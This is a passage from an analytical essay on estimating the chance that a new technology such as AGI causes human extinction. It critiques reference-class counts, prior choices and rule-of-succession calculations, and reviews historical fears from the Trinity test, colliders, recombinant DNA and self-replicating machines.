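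The share-based count avoids some of this, because nobody yet knows how emerging technologies will turn out. But it assumes that the share of threatening inventions has not changed since the Stone Age. It may also rest on very few cases. If the list of emerging technologies had about 200 entries, a share of 1.6% would mean three threatening ones. Adding a fourth would raise the count from 6.9 to 9.2 and lower the estimate from 6.3% to 4.9%, while removing one of the three would raise the estimate to 8.9%.

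The timeline is also selective. Surf Wiki's *Timeline of historic inventions*, a recent copy of the Wikipedia page, includes only non-incremental inventions that reliable sources widely recognise as having had a profound and lasting effect on the whole world. An invention that frightened people but had no lasting effect would be left out, even though humanity survived it. Leaving out such inventions lowers the count and raises the estimated chance of extinction. Anyone repeating the exercise today would have to accept this rule or use another list.

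A looser standard always lowers the estimate. Suppose a second analyst accepts every story that Freitas-Groff accepted, plus nine more categories that he would have found far-fetched. Her count is 18 and her estimate is 2.6%, about half of his. She has lowered the estimate without learning anything new about the next invention, by adding cases that nobody had much reason to worry about and counting each as a survival.

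### When one invention replaces another

Freitas-Groff grouped the 81 inventions into nine categories, which he describes as ones "within which one invention did not render an earlier one obsolete". The wording is hard to apply literally. He probably meant that an invention that replaces an older one, as the rifle replaced the musket, doesn't start a new category.

Even with that reading, many cases are unclear. A hydrogen bomb is far more powerful than a fission bomb, but it needs a fission bomb to set it off, so it hasn't made the older weapon obsolete. An analyst could treat them as one category because both are nuclear weapons, or as two because neither replaced the other. Because there are so few categories, a few decisions like this make a visible difference.

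| Categories counted | Chance for the next one |
|---|---|
| 3 | 12.5% |
| 6 | 7.1% |
| 9 | 5.0% |
| 12 | 3.8% |
| 18 | 2.6% |

The grouping rule also applies to the new invention. If AGI is a new category of technology, the matching estimate is 5.0%. If it is one more invention in a category that includes earlier AI systems, the estimate is 0.61%. Freitas-Groff includes both estimates in his average.

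### The time window

The 10-year counts are slightly larger than the 50-year counts. The tables give no reason, but it is probably that an invention counts as a survival only once it has existed for the whole window. A technology from 1990, for example, had existed for more than ten years but less than fifty when Freitas-Groff published his report in May 2023. The implied number of inventions on the timeline fits this explanation, rising from about 440 in the 50-year estimates to about 474 in the 10-year estimates, and so does the share-based count, which rises by the same 8%.

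A fixed window partly solves the problem that nuclear weapons are an unfinished trial. If a trial is the first fifty years after an invention, the trial for nuclear weapons ended in 1995. But the estimate for a new invention then also covers only its first fifty years. Freitas-Groff gives a chance of extinction at any time for several of his other reference classes, but not for inventions.

The ten-year and fifty-year estimates do not fit together well. If an invention had a 5.0% chance of causing extinction within fifty years, and the danger were the same every year, its chance of doing so in the first ten would be about 1%, but the published figure is 4.5%. Together, the two estimates place nine-tenths of the danger in the first decade and leave less than half a percentage point for the next forty years.

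This pattern appears because Freitas-Groff applied the Jeffreys prior to each window separately, not because of any evidence about inventions. Before any evidence, the prior gives a 50% chance of extinction within ten years and a 50% chance within fifty. Extinction within ten years also counts as extinction within fifty, so the two figures together imply no chance of extinction between the tenth year and the fiftieth. A consistent analyst would choose a prior for one window and derive the other from it, using some assumption about how the danger changes as a technology ages.

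The extra inventions in the 10-year count also suggest that threatening inventions may have become more common. If the explanation above is right, roughly 35 inventions on the timeline had passed their tenth year but not their fiftieth, and ten of them (29%) were threatening by the story test, compared with 18% of the older ones. The numbers are small, and it may be easier to think of frightening stories about recent technology. But if threatening inventions have become more common, today's share is too high to apply to earlier periods. The share-based count should then be lower than 6.9, which would push its estimate above 6.3%.

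### The 3.9% average

The report's summary gives a weighted average of 3.9% for the three 50-year estimates. This figure matches a weight of 0.33 on each estimate, but those weights add up to 0.99. Exact thirds would give 4.0%.

Equal weights fit poorly with Freitas-Groff's stated method of reducing the weight on estimates that largely repeat each other. The category count and the single-invention count use the same timeline and the same story test. If these two counts shared half the weight and the share-based count had the other half, the average would be 4.6%.

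Averaging the probabilities also gives short lists more influence than long ones. The three counts average about 32, and putting 32 into the formula gives 1.5%. Freitas-Groff also reports a geometric mean of 2.8%, a measure that a single low figure reduces more than it would an ordinary average. All of these are defensible ways to summarise the same three counts, and their results range from 1.5% to 4.6%.

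The average also mixes a risk per category with risks per invention, so it is unclear what it is the probability of. Averaging would make sense for someone who thought each way of counting was equally likely to be the right one for AGI. Someone with a reason to prefer one of them should use that estimate directly.

### The figures labelled "99th percentile"

Alongside each estimate, Freitas-Groff gives a much higher figure that he labels the 99th percentile. For the 50-year window these are 40% for categories, 5.5% for single inventions and 48.7% for the share-based count. He calculated them with the formula

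**1 − 0.01^(1/n)**

This is the upper bound at the 1% level, and for n = 9 it gives the same 40% as for the workshop's machine.

His summary correctly describes these figures as rates that would make the observed record very unlikely, but the tables mislabel them as 99th percentiles. A 99th percentile is a rate that has a 99% chance of being higher than the true one, given the prior and the record. It depends on the prior, while the upper bound doesn't use one, so the two can differ greatly.

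| Count | n | Published figure | 99th percentile of the Jeffreys posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categories | 9 | 40% | 30% |
| Single inventions | 81 | 5.5% | 4.0% |
| Share-based | 6.9 | 48.7% | 37% |

A person who accepted the Jeffreys prior and the count of nine categories would put the chance that the rate is above 40% at only 0.2%, not 1%. For 40% to be the true 99th percentile, the posterior would have to be Beta(1, 9), which requires a Beta(1, 0) prior. Hardly anyone would choose that prior, because it is proportional to 1/(1 − p) and so puts infinite weight on rates near 100%.

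The summary also gives an average of the three bounds, 31.4%, but each bound limits a different rate, so their average isn't a bound on any rate. The geometric mean he gives, 33.4%, is higher than the ordinary average, even though the low bound for single inventions should pull it down. The 33.4% appears to be an average of odds that he never converted back into a probability. Converting it gives 25%.

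The bounds are more useful for ruling out extreme views. Freitas-Groff argues that surviving so many technologies would be surprising if the chance of extinction were in the middle or high double digits. If each category had a 50% chance of causing extinction, the probability of surviving nine would be 1 in 512, or about 1 in 120 with the share-based count. Choosing a different ordinary prior would do little to make a 50% rate plausible.

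The argument depends on the quality of the list. Suppose only three of the nine categories had a real chance of causing extinction, and the others were included because someone could imagine how they might. At a rate of 50% per category, humanity would survive all three one time in eight, which is too likely to rule out that rate.

### How much weight the estimate can bear

Freitas-Groff describes the report as a rough, non-academic exercise and says he is somewhat loose about the exact model. The two main weaknesses he lists for this part are that the definition of a threatening invention is subjective and that the result depends heavily on the prior. He thinks this is perhaps the reference class to which AGI most obviously belongs, but when he combines his classes, he gives it far less weight than the effects of intelligent species on other animals or estimates for other suggested causes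 of extinction.

Some critics doubt that any reference class is close enough. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay on Normal Tech, argues that even political shocks such as the collapse of the Soviet Union are far less unusual than extinction from AI. This is a reasonable objection to the category count, since the technologies in it may have little in common besides a story about the danger they pose. It is a weaker objection to the modest claim that surviving many frightening technologies is some evidence about the next one.

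Freitas-Groff gives two reasons for thinking the extinction estimate is too high. The better one is that the estimate starts from 50%. This suggests that 5% is high for an average threatening invention, though someone could still reasonably give more than 5% for a particular one. His other reason is that the estimate leaves out information, but that information could move it either way. For example, evidence that AGI is more dangerous than a typical item on the list would raise it.

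He expects people to adjust his figures and recommends using odds to do it. A probability of 5% is odds of 1 to 19. If an analyst finds evidence that is four times as likely if the invention will cause extinction as if it won't, she multiplies the odds by four, which gives 4 to 19, or 17%. If she starts from the single-invention estimate of 0.61%, the same evidence raises it to only 2.4%. The choice of count therefore still matters after the update, because two people who agree about the evidence but start from different counts will differ by a factor of about seven.

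### Inventions that transformed the world

Freitas-Groff made a parallel estimate of how often inventions change the world as much as writing or the Industrial Revolution did. Here the record contains successes. With k transformations among n inventions, the Jeffreys prior gives

**(k + 0.5)/(n + 1)**

For the 50-year window, he got 17.8% for an invention that might have seemed potentially transformative beforehand, and 1.25% for any invention on the timeline. The counts again have to be worked out from the results. Five transformations among about 30 potentially transformative inventions, and the same five among about 440 inventions in all, reproduce his figures closely. For the 10-year window, six transformations among about 32 and about 474 do the same. (His notes describe the counts behind these two estimates differently, and may have ended up beside the wrong rows.)

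The table shows how much the choice of prior matters with and without successes.

| Record | Observed frequency | Jeffreys prior | Uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extinctions in 9 categories | 0% | 5.0% | 9.1% |
| 5 transformations in 30 potentially transformative inventions | 17% | 18% | 19% |
| 5 transformations in 440 inventions | 1.14% | 1.25% | 1.36% |

Switching from the Jeffreys prior to the uniform prior raises the estimate for a potentially transformative invention by only about 5%, because the five real events outweigh the half an event that the Jeffreys prior adds. No technology has caused human extinction, so there are no real events to outweigh the prior in that case. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* argues more generally that when rival theories predict the record almost equally well, the result depends mostly on their prior odds.

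When there are successes to count, the estimate still depends on which inventions are listed. The chance of transformation is 14 times higher for potentially transformative inventions than for all inventions on the timeline, a wider gap than the tenfold one between the extinction estimates. Deciding whether a transformation happened also takes judgement, while there would be no doubt about an extinction. Historians could disagree about whether a particular invention changed the world as much as writing did, and counting four or six transformations among the 30 instead of five would move the estimate to about 15% or 21%.

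The estimate for a potentially transformative invention is 19.5% within ten years and 17.8% within fifty. For a single invention, the fifty-year figure could not be lower, because anything that happens within ten years also happens within fifty. The ten-year figure is probably higher because its list adds newer inventions, one of which counts as a transformation. Since the two figures describe different groups of inventions, subtracting one from the other doesn't show what happens between the tenth year and the fiftieth.

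The upper bounds for transformation are also too high for the test they are meant to represent. Freitas-Groff gives 53.7% for potentially transformative inventions, which matches his formula for an unbroken run of survivals with n set to about 6, the number of inventions per transformation. That formula would fit a record of no transformations in six inventions, but the actual record is five in 30. The corrected bound is about 38%, the rate at which five or fewer transformations in 30 inventions would have a 1% chance. The same correction lowers the bound for all inventions on the timeline from 5.1% to about 3%.

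Freitas-Groff thinks the transformation estimates are fairly informative, and about right or slightly too low for AGI. He uses them as one estimate of the share of human resources that an AI system would come to control, though he acknowledges that a probability is quite different from a share. An 18% chance that AI transforms everything and a certainty that it takes over 18% of the economy have the same average, but a government would prepare for them very differently.

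## Counting years, people or output instead of inventions

An analyst can avoid judging which inventions were threatening by counting something easier to measure, such as years of technological development, the people who lived in those years or what they produced. Her choice among these can move the estimated risk of extinction for the same century from 1% to 90%.

### Drawing balls from an urn

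*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back, because they cannot un-invent a technology. Bostrom thinks humanity has not yet drawn a black ball, and he attributes this to luck.

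He classes nuclear weapons as a grey ball because a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. They would have been a black ball if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery.

Bostrom's black balls cover much more than extinction. He counts civilisation as devastated if at least 15% of the world's population dies, or if world output falls by more than half for over a decade. Extinction appears only as part of a separate version of his hypothesis. "By default" means that devastation is almost certain unless governments gain far stronger powers of policing and international coordination than they have now, so humanity could in principle draw a black ball and survive.

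This breadth creates a problem for Laplace's rule of succession. If no invention has caused devastation or extinction, the rule gives both the same probability. But extinction is only the worst kind of devastation, so it must be less likely than devastation as a whole.

A technology's danger may also take time to appear. Bostrom describes technologies that only specialists could use at first and that might take several years to come within reach of an average person. Some inventions that look harmless may therefore be too recent to judge.

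Bostrom gives no probability that the urn contains a black ball. He calls it an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that there isn't one.

### Harling's four estimates

Robert Harling's forum post of 2020 turned the urn into a calculation. He took a black ball to mean extinction, gave every draw the same unknown chance of being black, and used the uniform prior. Since that prior gives a 1/(n + 1) chance of surviving n draws, the chance of surviving m more is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). The chance of at least one extinction in those m draws is the remainder:

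**1 − (n + 1)/(n + m + 1) = m/(n + m + 1)**

When m = 1, this reduces to Laplace's rule. The chance reaches one half when m = n + 1, which is why *Limitations of Laplace’s rule of succession* summarizes the rule as predicting that a trend will last about as long again as it already has.

Harling applied the formula to the coming century in four ways. The last two columns of the table are worked out from his results.

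| What Harling counted | Chance of extinction in the coming century | Size of the coming century relative to the record | Chance with the Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years, with 10,000 years of invention so far | 1% | 0.01 | 0.5% |
| Years, with 250 years of invention so far | 28.4% | 0.4 | 15% |
| Person-years | 62% | 1.6 | 38% |
| Economic output | 90% | 9 | 68% |

Switching to the Jeffreys prior at most halves an estimate, while switching from 10,000 years to economic output multiplies it by 90. (All four also ignore the observation selection effect.)

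The formula also holds for a finite urn. Suppose the urn contains 1,000 balls and every number of black ones, from 0 to 1,000, is equally likely at the start. After 81 draws without a black ball, the chance that at least one of the other 919 is black is 919/1,001, or 92%. Under this prior, people would have to draw about half the balls, all of them not black, before it became more likely than not that the urn contained no black ball.

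### Changing the size of a draw

Harling argued that the unit hardly matters. This is true of the unit's size, as long as there are many draws. If each year contains k draws, the formula becomes km/(kn + km + 1), which equals m/(n + m + 1/k), and 1/k approaches zero as k grows. For a century that follows 250 safe years, the estimated chance of extinction is 27.8% with one draw per decade, 28.5% with one per year and 28.6% with one per month.

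The size does matter when there are few draws. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, describe two seismologists who have watched a region for a decade without an earthquake. Ada treats the decade as a single trial and gives a 2/3 chance of another quiet decade. Byron treats it as ten yearly trials and gets 11/21, or about 52%. They disagree because they started from different priors, with Ada's giving a quiet decade a chance of 1/2 and Byron's giving it 1/11.

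Sevilla and Erdil's solution is to cut time into ever smaller pieces. Suppose T years have passed without an event, and divide them into N equal pieces. The next t years then contain Nt/T pieces, and the chance that they pass without an event is

(N + 1)/(N + Nt/T + 1)

As N grows, this approaches 1/(1 + t/T), so the chance of at least one event is t/(T + t). Both seismologists would now give another quiet decade a chance of 1/2. For Harling's two counts of years, the new rule gives 0.99% and 28.6%, almost the same as his own figures.

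Sevilla and Erdil reach the same rule another way. They describe the events by an average rate per year, λ, and look for a prior that stays the same whether time is measured in days or decades. The only such prior is proportional to 1/λ. Like the improper priors described earlier, it stays improper until an event happens. Adding one imaginary event makes the posterior proper and again gives 1/(1 + t/T).

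Sevilla and Erdil acknowledge that the imaginary event makes low rates artificially unlikely, so the rule works poorly when there is good reason to expect a long wait. They also advise against using it when the observed period is much shorter than the period being forecast. Harling's estimate from economic output has this problem, because the future it covers is nine times as large as the record.

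### Changing what is counted

Counting people or output instead of years changes the size of the future relative to the past, while counting months instead of years does not. Davidson calls a change of unit trivial if it only divides the same quantity into larger or smaller pieces. When he started from a 50% chance of success on the first trial, his probability that researchers would build AGI by 2036 ranged from 14% to 71%, depending on whether he counted years, research effort or computing power.

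Harling's person-years show the same effect. Ten billion people living through the coming century would add a trillion person-years, so a ratio of 1.6 between future and past person-years implies a record of roughly 600 billion. World population figures give about that total for the last 250 years. If he calculated it this way, his estimate rose from 28.4% to 62% only because more people will be alive than in the past. Counting person-years is reasonable if larger populations make more discoveries. Bostrom says the urn would be more realistic with a crowd of prospectors reaching in at once.

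Economic output is harder to defend. If output grows steadily at a rate g, the next t years will produce e^(gt) − 1 times as much as all previous years together, and the chance of extinction works out as

**1 − e^(−gt)**

If output grows 2.3% a year, the formula gives a 90% chance of extinction over a century, matching Harling's figure. This amounts to a constant risk of about 2.3% a year for as long as growth continues. Survival never lowers the estimate, because the output expected over the next century grows as fast as the total produced so far. With the same steady growth, someone using this method a hundred years ago would also have given a 90% chance of extinction over the following century.

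An analyst could instead suppose that each doubling of output carries the same risk, whatever its size in dollars. If growth is steady, doublings arrive at regular intervals, so counting them gives the same result as counting years, and 250 years of growth again give 28.6%. A record of zero extinctions doesn't show whether risk depends on dollars of output or on doublings.

Harling's lowest estimate depends on counting very old years. The year 5000 BC produced far less new technology than a recent year, but the 10,000-year count gives them equal weight. Davidson faced the same problem when he considered counting attempts at AGI from ancient times, so he reduced the weight of each early year to match a measure of activity. The table applies his weights to extinction, using the uniform prior and assuming that each coming year counts the same as an average year between 1956 and 2020.

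| Weight given to each year | Length of 5000 BC to 1956, in modern years | Chance of extinction in the coming century |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | About 7,000 | 1.4% |
| World population | 168 | 30% |
| World economic growth | 220 | 26% |
| Growth in French output per person | 139 | 33% |

Davidson used French output per person as a rough measure of technological progress in leading countries. All three ways of adjusting for activity give an estimate close to the one based on 250 years, so the 1% figure comes almost entirely from giving ancient years full weight.

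*Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* recommends starting the count when the event becomes significantly more likely, and averaging over several dates when none stands out. Equal weights on Harling's two start dates give about 15%. The post also suggests shifting weight towards the start date that makes the record more likely. Under the uniform prior, humanity had a 1 in 251 chance of surviving 250 yearly draws and a 1 in 10,001 chance of surviving 10,000, so nearly all the weight moves to the later date, and the average rises to 27.8%. Strangely, the longer record of survival loses its influence because the prior made extinction likely thousands of years ago.

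The choice of record matters less when the starting value is lower. Suppose an analyst starts by giving the first year a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction, with one virtual extinction. Her estimate for the coming century is 7.4% after 250 safe years and 0.9% after 10,000. If she starts from 1 in 10,000 instead, the estimates are 0.97% and 0.5%. These differ by a factor of about two, compared with nearly 30 under the uniform prior.

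Whether to count years depends on how the danger arises. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) uses a distinction from Bostrom's earlier work between state risks and step risks. State risks, such as those from asteroid strikes or existing nuclear arsenals, build up for as long as humanity is exposed to them. Step risks come with a single event, such as the creation of the first artificial superintelligence or a physics experiment that might go wrong the first time. Counting years makes sense for state risks, but counting inventions or experiments makes more sense for step risks. Harling's count of years would give the coming century the same risk even if all invention stopped tomorrow, which is reasonable for weapons that already exist but not for new inventions.

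### One invention or a whole category

The size of a draw also explains much of the gap between Freitas-Groff's estimates for a category and for a single invention. After 81 survivals, the Jeffreys prior gives a chance of 81.5/82 of surviving the next invention, 82.5/83 for the one after that, and so on up to 89.5/90 for the ninth. Multiplying the nine fractions gives a 94.9% chance of surviving all nine inventions, so the chance of extinction is the 5.1% mentioned earlier.

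This is close to the 5% for one category because both calculations look ahead by one ninth of the record. When there are many trials, the chance of extinction under the Jeffreys prior is approximately

**1 − √(n/(n + m))**

and only the ratio of m to n affects it. For a ninth of the record it gives 5.1%, however finely the analyst divides history.

Two analysts who agree about the past can therefore still disagree about how many inventions a new technology should count as. The table shows the chance of extinction after 81 survivals if the new technology counts as one invention or as several.

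| Number of inventions the new technology counts as | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61% |
| 3 | 1.8% |
| 9 | 5.1% |
| 27 | 13% |

A regulator deciding whether to approve a single device would want a figure near the top of this table, while a government deciding whether to open up a field of research would want one further down, because the field will produce many inventions.

Categories are also unlikely to be equal in size. Suppose one of the nine contained 41 inventions and the other eight contained five each. Counting inventions, a new category of 41 would carry a risk of 18.5% and a new category of five would carry 2.9%, whereas counting categories gives 5% for both.

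Splitting a category into inventions makes sense only if each invention is a separate test. Bostrom, who compares inventions to balls drawn from an urn, suggests imagining strings between some of the balls, so that pulling out one drags out others. If nine inventions are safe or dangerous for the same reason, we learn little more from surviving all nine than from surviving one, so counting categories is better.

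### If later inventions are more dangerous

All these formulas treat the trials as exchangeable, which they are not if later inventions are more dangerous. A reader of *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* similarly objected that AGI should become more likely as technology improves. Bostrom also notes that some technologies have to come before others, so his urn should be shaped like a tube, and the dangerous balls may lie deeper in it.

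One simple remedy is to give older survivals less weight. Let p be the chance that the next category causes extinction, and suppose the chance of surviving some earlier category was (1 − p)^w. When p is small, the earlier category was about w times as dangerous as the next one. The chance of surviving the whole record is then (1 − p)^W, where W is the sum of all the weights. With a Jeffreys prior for p, the estimate for the next category is

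**0.5/(W + 1)**

If the danger rises by 25% from each category to the next, the latest survival counts as 1/1.25, or 0.8, of a survival. The one before it counts as 0.64, and so on back to the first. The nine weights add up to 3.5, which raises the estimate from 5% to 11%.

| Change in danger from one category to the next | Nine survivals count as | Chance for the next category | Chance over the next nine |
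|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by 20% | 32.3 | 1.5% | 6% |
| Falls by 10% | 15.8 | 3.0% | 15% |
| No change | 9 | 5.0% | 29% |
| Rises by 10% | 5.8 | 7.4% | 45% |
| Rises by 25% | 3.5 | 11% | 64% |
| Doubles | 1.0 | 25% | 95% |

The trend affects the long-range forecast most, because it makes both old survivals less informative and future inventions more dangerous. It also limits how far a long history of survival can lower the estimate. If danger rises by 25% per category, even an endless record counts as only four survivals, so the estimate can never fall below 10%.

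The danger could also rise more slowly. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a study of economic growth and extinction risk, includes a model in which the risk at any moment is proportional to the logarithm of consumption. When consumption grows exponentially, this risk rises by equal amounts in equal periods. If the danger of inventions also rose in equal steps from zero, a record of any length would count as if it were half as long. The Jeffreys estimates would become 9.1% after nine categories and 1.2% after 81 inventions, about double the originals. The study also considers a risk that rises towards a ceiling. Once the danger has levelled off, recent survivals count almost in full, and only the early ones count for much less. Both patterns are modelling assumptions, not findings from the historical record.

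Part of the increase in the table comes from the prior. As past survivals are given less weight, the estimate moves back towards the Jeffreys prior's mean of 50%. An analyst who starts from Beta(1, 99), with a mean of 1% for the next category, gets 0.92% if all nine survivals count in full and 0.99% if danger doubles each time. Discounting the record changes her estimate little because it depends mostly on her prior. But she would need to justify her 1% as an estimate for the next category rather than for an average past category.

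### If defences improve

Knowledge and defences also grow, and the top two rows of the table cover the case where they grow faster than the dangers. Past categories were then riskier for the people who faced them than the next one will be for us, so surviving them is stronger evidence of safety. If danger falls by 20% per category, surviving nine categories is as much evidence as surviving 32 that were each as dangerous as the next one. Even if people go on inventing forever, the chance that any future category causes extinction is then only about 7%, whereas with no trend extinction would eventually be certain.

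Bostrom describes a vulnerability as opening when somebody discovers a dangerous technology, and closing when another technology makes it affordable to prevent unacceptable damage. In his urn metaphor, one ball can therefore change the colour of those still inside. Better monitoring of disease outbreaks, one of his examples of a protective technology, might turn a future biological invention from black to grey.

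Bostrom doesn't expect a defence to be found for every dangerous technology. Protection against nuclear weapons may never be possible, and with some technologies attackers might keep their advantage however far science advances. The order of discovery also matters, because people are exposed until a defence arrives, so he recommends speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. If governments followed this advice, new inventions would be safer than past ones, and an estimate based only on the past record would be too high.

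## Inventions that were feared in their own time

Freitas-Groff's list depends on frightening stories that someone in 2023 could construct about old inventions. An analyst could instead count only the inventions that surviving documents show people feared at the time. This is closer to the definition of a threatening invention, which refers to what a reasonable observer might have feared then. Five cases show what such a count would involve: the ignition of the atmosphere, nuclear arsenals, genetic engineering, particle colliders and self-replicating machines.

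### Igniting the atmosphere

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked colleagues at Berkeley whether an atomic bomb might heat the air so much that its nitrogen nuclei would start to fuse. If fusion released energy faster than the hot air lost it, the reaction would spread through the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon lead the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, took the question to his superior, Arthur Compton. According to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), the two men decided that they needed further experiments to rule out such a reaction. Hans Bethe, who later headed the theory division at Los Alamos, estimated that the chance was very low. But nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse when the physicists exploded the first bomb, in the Trinity test of July 1945.

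A year later, Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin wrote up the argument in a classified report. Their calculation had three steps:

1. They worked out how fast fusion would release energy in hot air. In the more pessimistic version, they assumed that any two nitrogen nuclei that touched would fuse.
2. They worked out how fast the hot air would lose energy as X-rays, which escape easily because air is transparent to them.
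3. They divided the rate of loss by the rate of production and called the result the safety factor. If it is above 1, the air cools and the fire dies out.

They found that the safety factor stayed above 1 at every temperature, although it shrank as the air got hotter. Only bombs much larger than those planned at the time could reach the most worrying temperatures, and even at those temperatures they expected another cooling effect to stop the reaction.

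Some of the hydrogen bombs that followed released about a thousand times as much energy as the Trinity bomb. Underwater tests caused further worry because water is denser than air and contains more hydrogen. In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure the missing fusion rates, without directly telling the experimenters why. The measured rates were lower than Teller's group had assumed. The atmosphere did not ignite even when the Soviet Union exploded a 50-megaton bomb in 1961.

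The best-known probability for this case is poorly sourced. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Compton had approved the Trinity test after calculations put the chance of catastrophe slightly below a set limit. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, gives the limit as three in a million, while Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, gives it as one in three million. Kent points out that the 1946 report contains no probability and nothing from which to derive one. When he asked Bethe about Compton's figure in 2000, Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up and said it was far too large.

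### Nuclear arsenals

Physicists also feared that nuclear weapons could do great harm without igniting the atmosphere. Reines (1947), in *Radioactive Pollution of the Earth's Atmosphere*, a classified Los Alamos report, estimated how many bombs it would take to contaminate the air. Wellerstein (2012), in *In Search of a Bigger Boom*, retells a colleague's story that Teller kept a list of hypothetical weapons on his office blackboard. For the largest, he listed the delivery method as "Backyard", because it would probably kill everyone on Earth wherever it went off. In the 1980s, climate scientists feared that smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests around the world.

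No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. For nuclear weapons to cause extinction, a large nuclear war would have to begin and then kill everyone. Eight decades without such a war are some evidence about how likely one is, but they don't show how many people would survive it.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to the DNA of another. In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and several colleagues published a letter asking scientists to hold off on certain experiments, such as putting genes from tumour viruses into bacteria. They feared that an altered strain might escape and spread, because the usual laboratory bacterium, *E. coli*, also lives in the human gut.

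In February 1975, about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most recombinant DNA research could go ahead if laboratories matched their precautions to the estimated danger, and that researchers should put off the most dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health issued rules along these lines in 1976 and began to loosen them a few years later, and no epidemic followed.

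The scientists at Asilomar ranked experiments by judgement and did not calculate a probability of disaster. Later calculations in this field have done little to settle that probability. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) surveys 67 claims about the probability of such disasters. It compares two estimates of the risk that experiments on altered influenza viruses would start a pandemic, which use the same simple model but differ by a factor of more than ten million.

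### Particle colliders

Fears about colliders predate the machines that made those fears famous. Kapusta (2008), in *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks*, describes an early case at the Bevalac, a Berkeley accelerator that smashed atomic nuclei together. In the early 1970s, theorists had suggested that very dense nuclear matter might be more stable than the ordinary kind. If so, a lump of it could sink into the Earth and consume the planet within seconds. A committee met in private and produced a one-page report in May 1979. By then the Bevalac had been running with light nuclei for about five years, and the laboratory went ahead with the upgrade to heavy nuclei such as uranium, which was still two years away.

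In 1999 a similar concern arose about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in New York State. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, examined three possible disasters:

- a black hole that would swallow ordinary matter;
- a collapse of empty space into a more stable state, which would spread outwards at the speed of light;
- a "strangelet", a lump of hypothetical quark matter that would convert everything it touched.

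They found gravity far too weak at RHIC to form a black hole. For the second danger, they used the collisions that cosmic rays produce in nature. About 10^47 comparable collisions had taken place in the part of the universe that could have affected us, against about 2 × 10^11 planned at RHIC. Dividing the second number by the first gives a limit of 2 × 10^−36 on the risk from RHIC. This is a zero-numerator calculation with an enormous record, and Laplace's rule gives almost exactly the same figure. (A collapse of empty space would have left nobody to count it, so the record also suffers from an observation selection effect.)

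For strangelets to be dangerous, strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it would have to last long enough to do harm, collisions would have to be able to make them, and they would have to be negatively charged. Jaffe and colleagues thought each condition unlikely. They also noted that cosmic rays had struck the Moon for billions of years without turning it into strange matter. However, using the Moon's survival to limit the estimated risk at RHIC requires further assumptions about how strangelets form and slow down.

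Kent objected to how the reviewers described the limits from the Moon. The first version of the review said that the least favourable limit on the chance of destroying the Earth left a comfortable margin of error. That limit was 1 in 10,000 by Kent's account, or 1 in 5,000 according to *The Black Hole Case* (2009). After his objection, the reviewers refined the calculation, which lowered the limits tenfold, withdrew the reassuring language, and relied mainly on their theoretical arguments. Kent calculated that even a limit of 1 in 100,000 allows for 60,000 expected deaths, but he stressed that a limit is not an estimate of the risk, which could be zero.

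A second team also used evidence from the stars and concluded, in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, that RHIC was safe "beyond reasonable doubt" and would be safe even if it ran for 500 million years. Kent showed that the second claim was a mistake. The team's upper limit on the chance of disaster was 2 in 100 million for each ten years of operation. Over 500 million years that adds up to 1, which doesn't rule out any level of risk.

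The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva raised the problem of how far to trust such arguments. The physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10^−40 for a black-hole disaster there. According to *Probing the Improbable* (2008), an assessor also has to consider that the safety argument might be wrong:

**P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed)**

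The paper assumes, for the sake of argument, a chance of only 1 in 10,000 that the LHC safety case is seriously flawed. It argues that putting the chance of disaster given a flaw below 0.15% would be too bold without further argument. Multiplying these gives about 1 in 7 million, which is more than 10^33 times Mangano's figure. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) uses a much higher chance of error, between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, partly because reviewers had found flawed statistics in about a tenth of articles in two leading journals. That range is too pessimistic as a guide to the danger, since most errors in a paper don't change its conclusion, and a machine may be safe even if the argument for its safety is bad. Still, once the calculated risk is small enough, most of the remaining risk comes from the possibility of a mistake in the calculation or the argument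 behind it.

Both colliders have since operated for years without any such disaster.

### Self-replicating machines

In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer K. Eric Drexler imagined molecule-sized machines that could copy themselves. If each machine took 1,000 seconds to make a copy, one machine would become more than 68 billion in ten hours, after 36 doublings. Given enough raw material, the machines would outweigh the Earth in less than two days. People called this scenario "grey goo".

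The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes machines that find fuel and materials everywhere and never slow down. In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular factories would not need free-roaming replicators. Nobody has built a machine like the one Drexler imagined.

### Deciding which fears count as trials

The physicists who feared that the Trinity bomb would ignite the air could compare the energy such a reaction would gain with the energy it would lose. If their analysis was right, ignition was impossible, and humanity would have survived the test whether 1% or 50% of feared inventions turn out to be deadly. Surviving it therefore provides almost no information about that share, which suggests leaving refuted fears out of the count.

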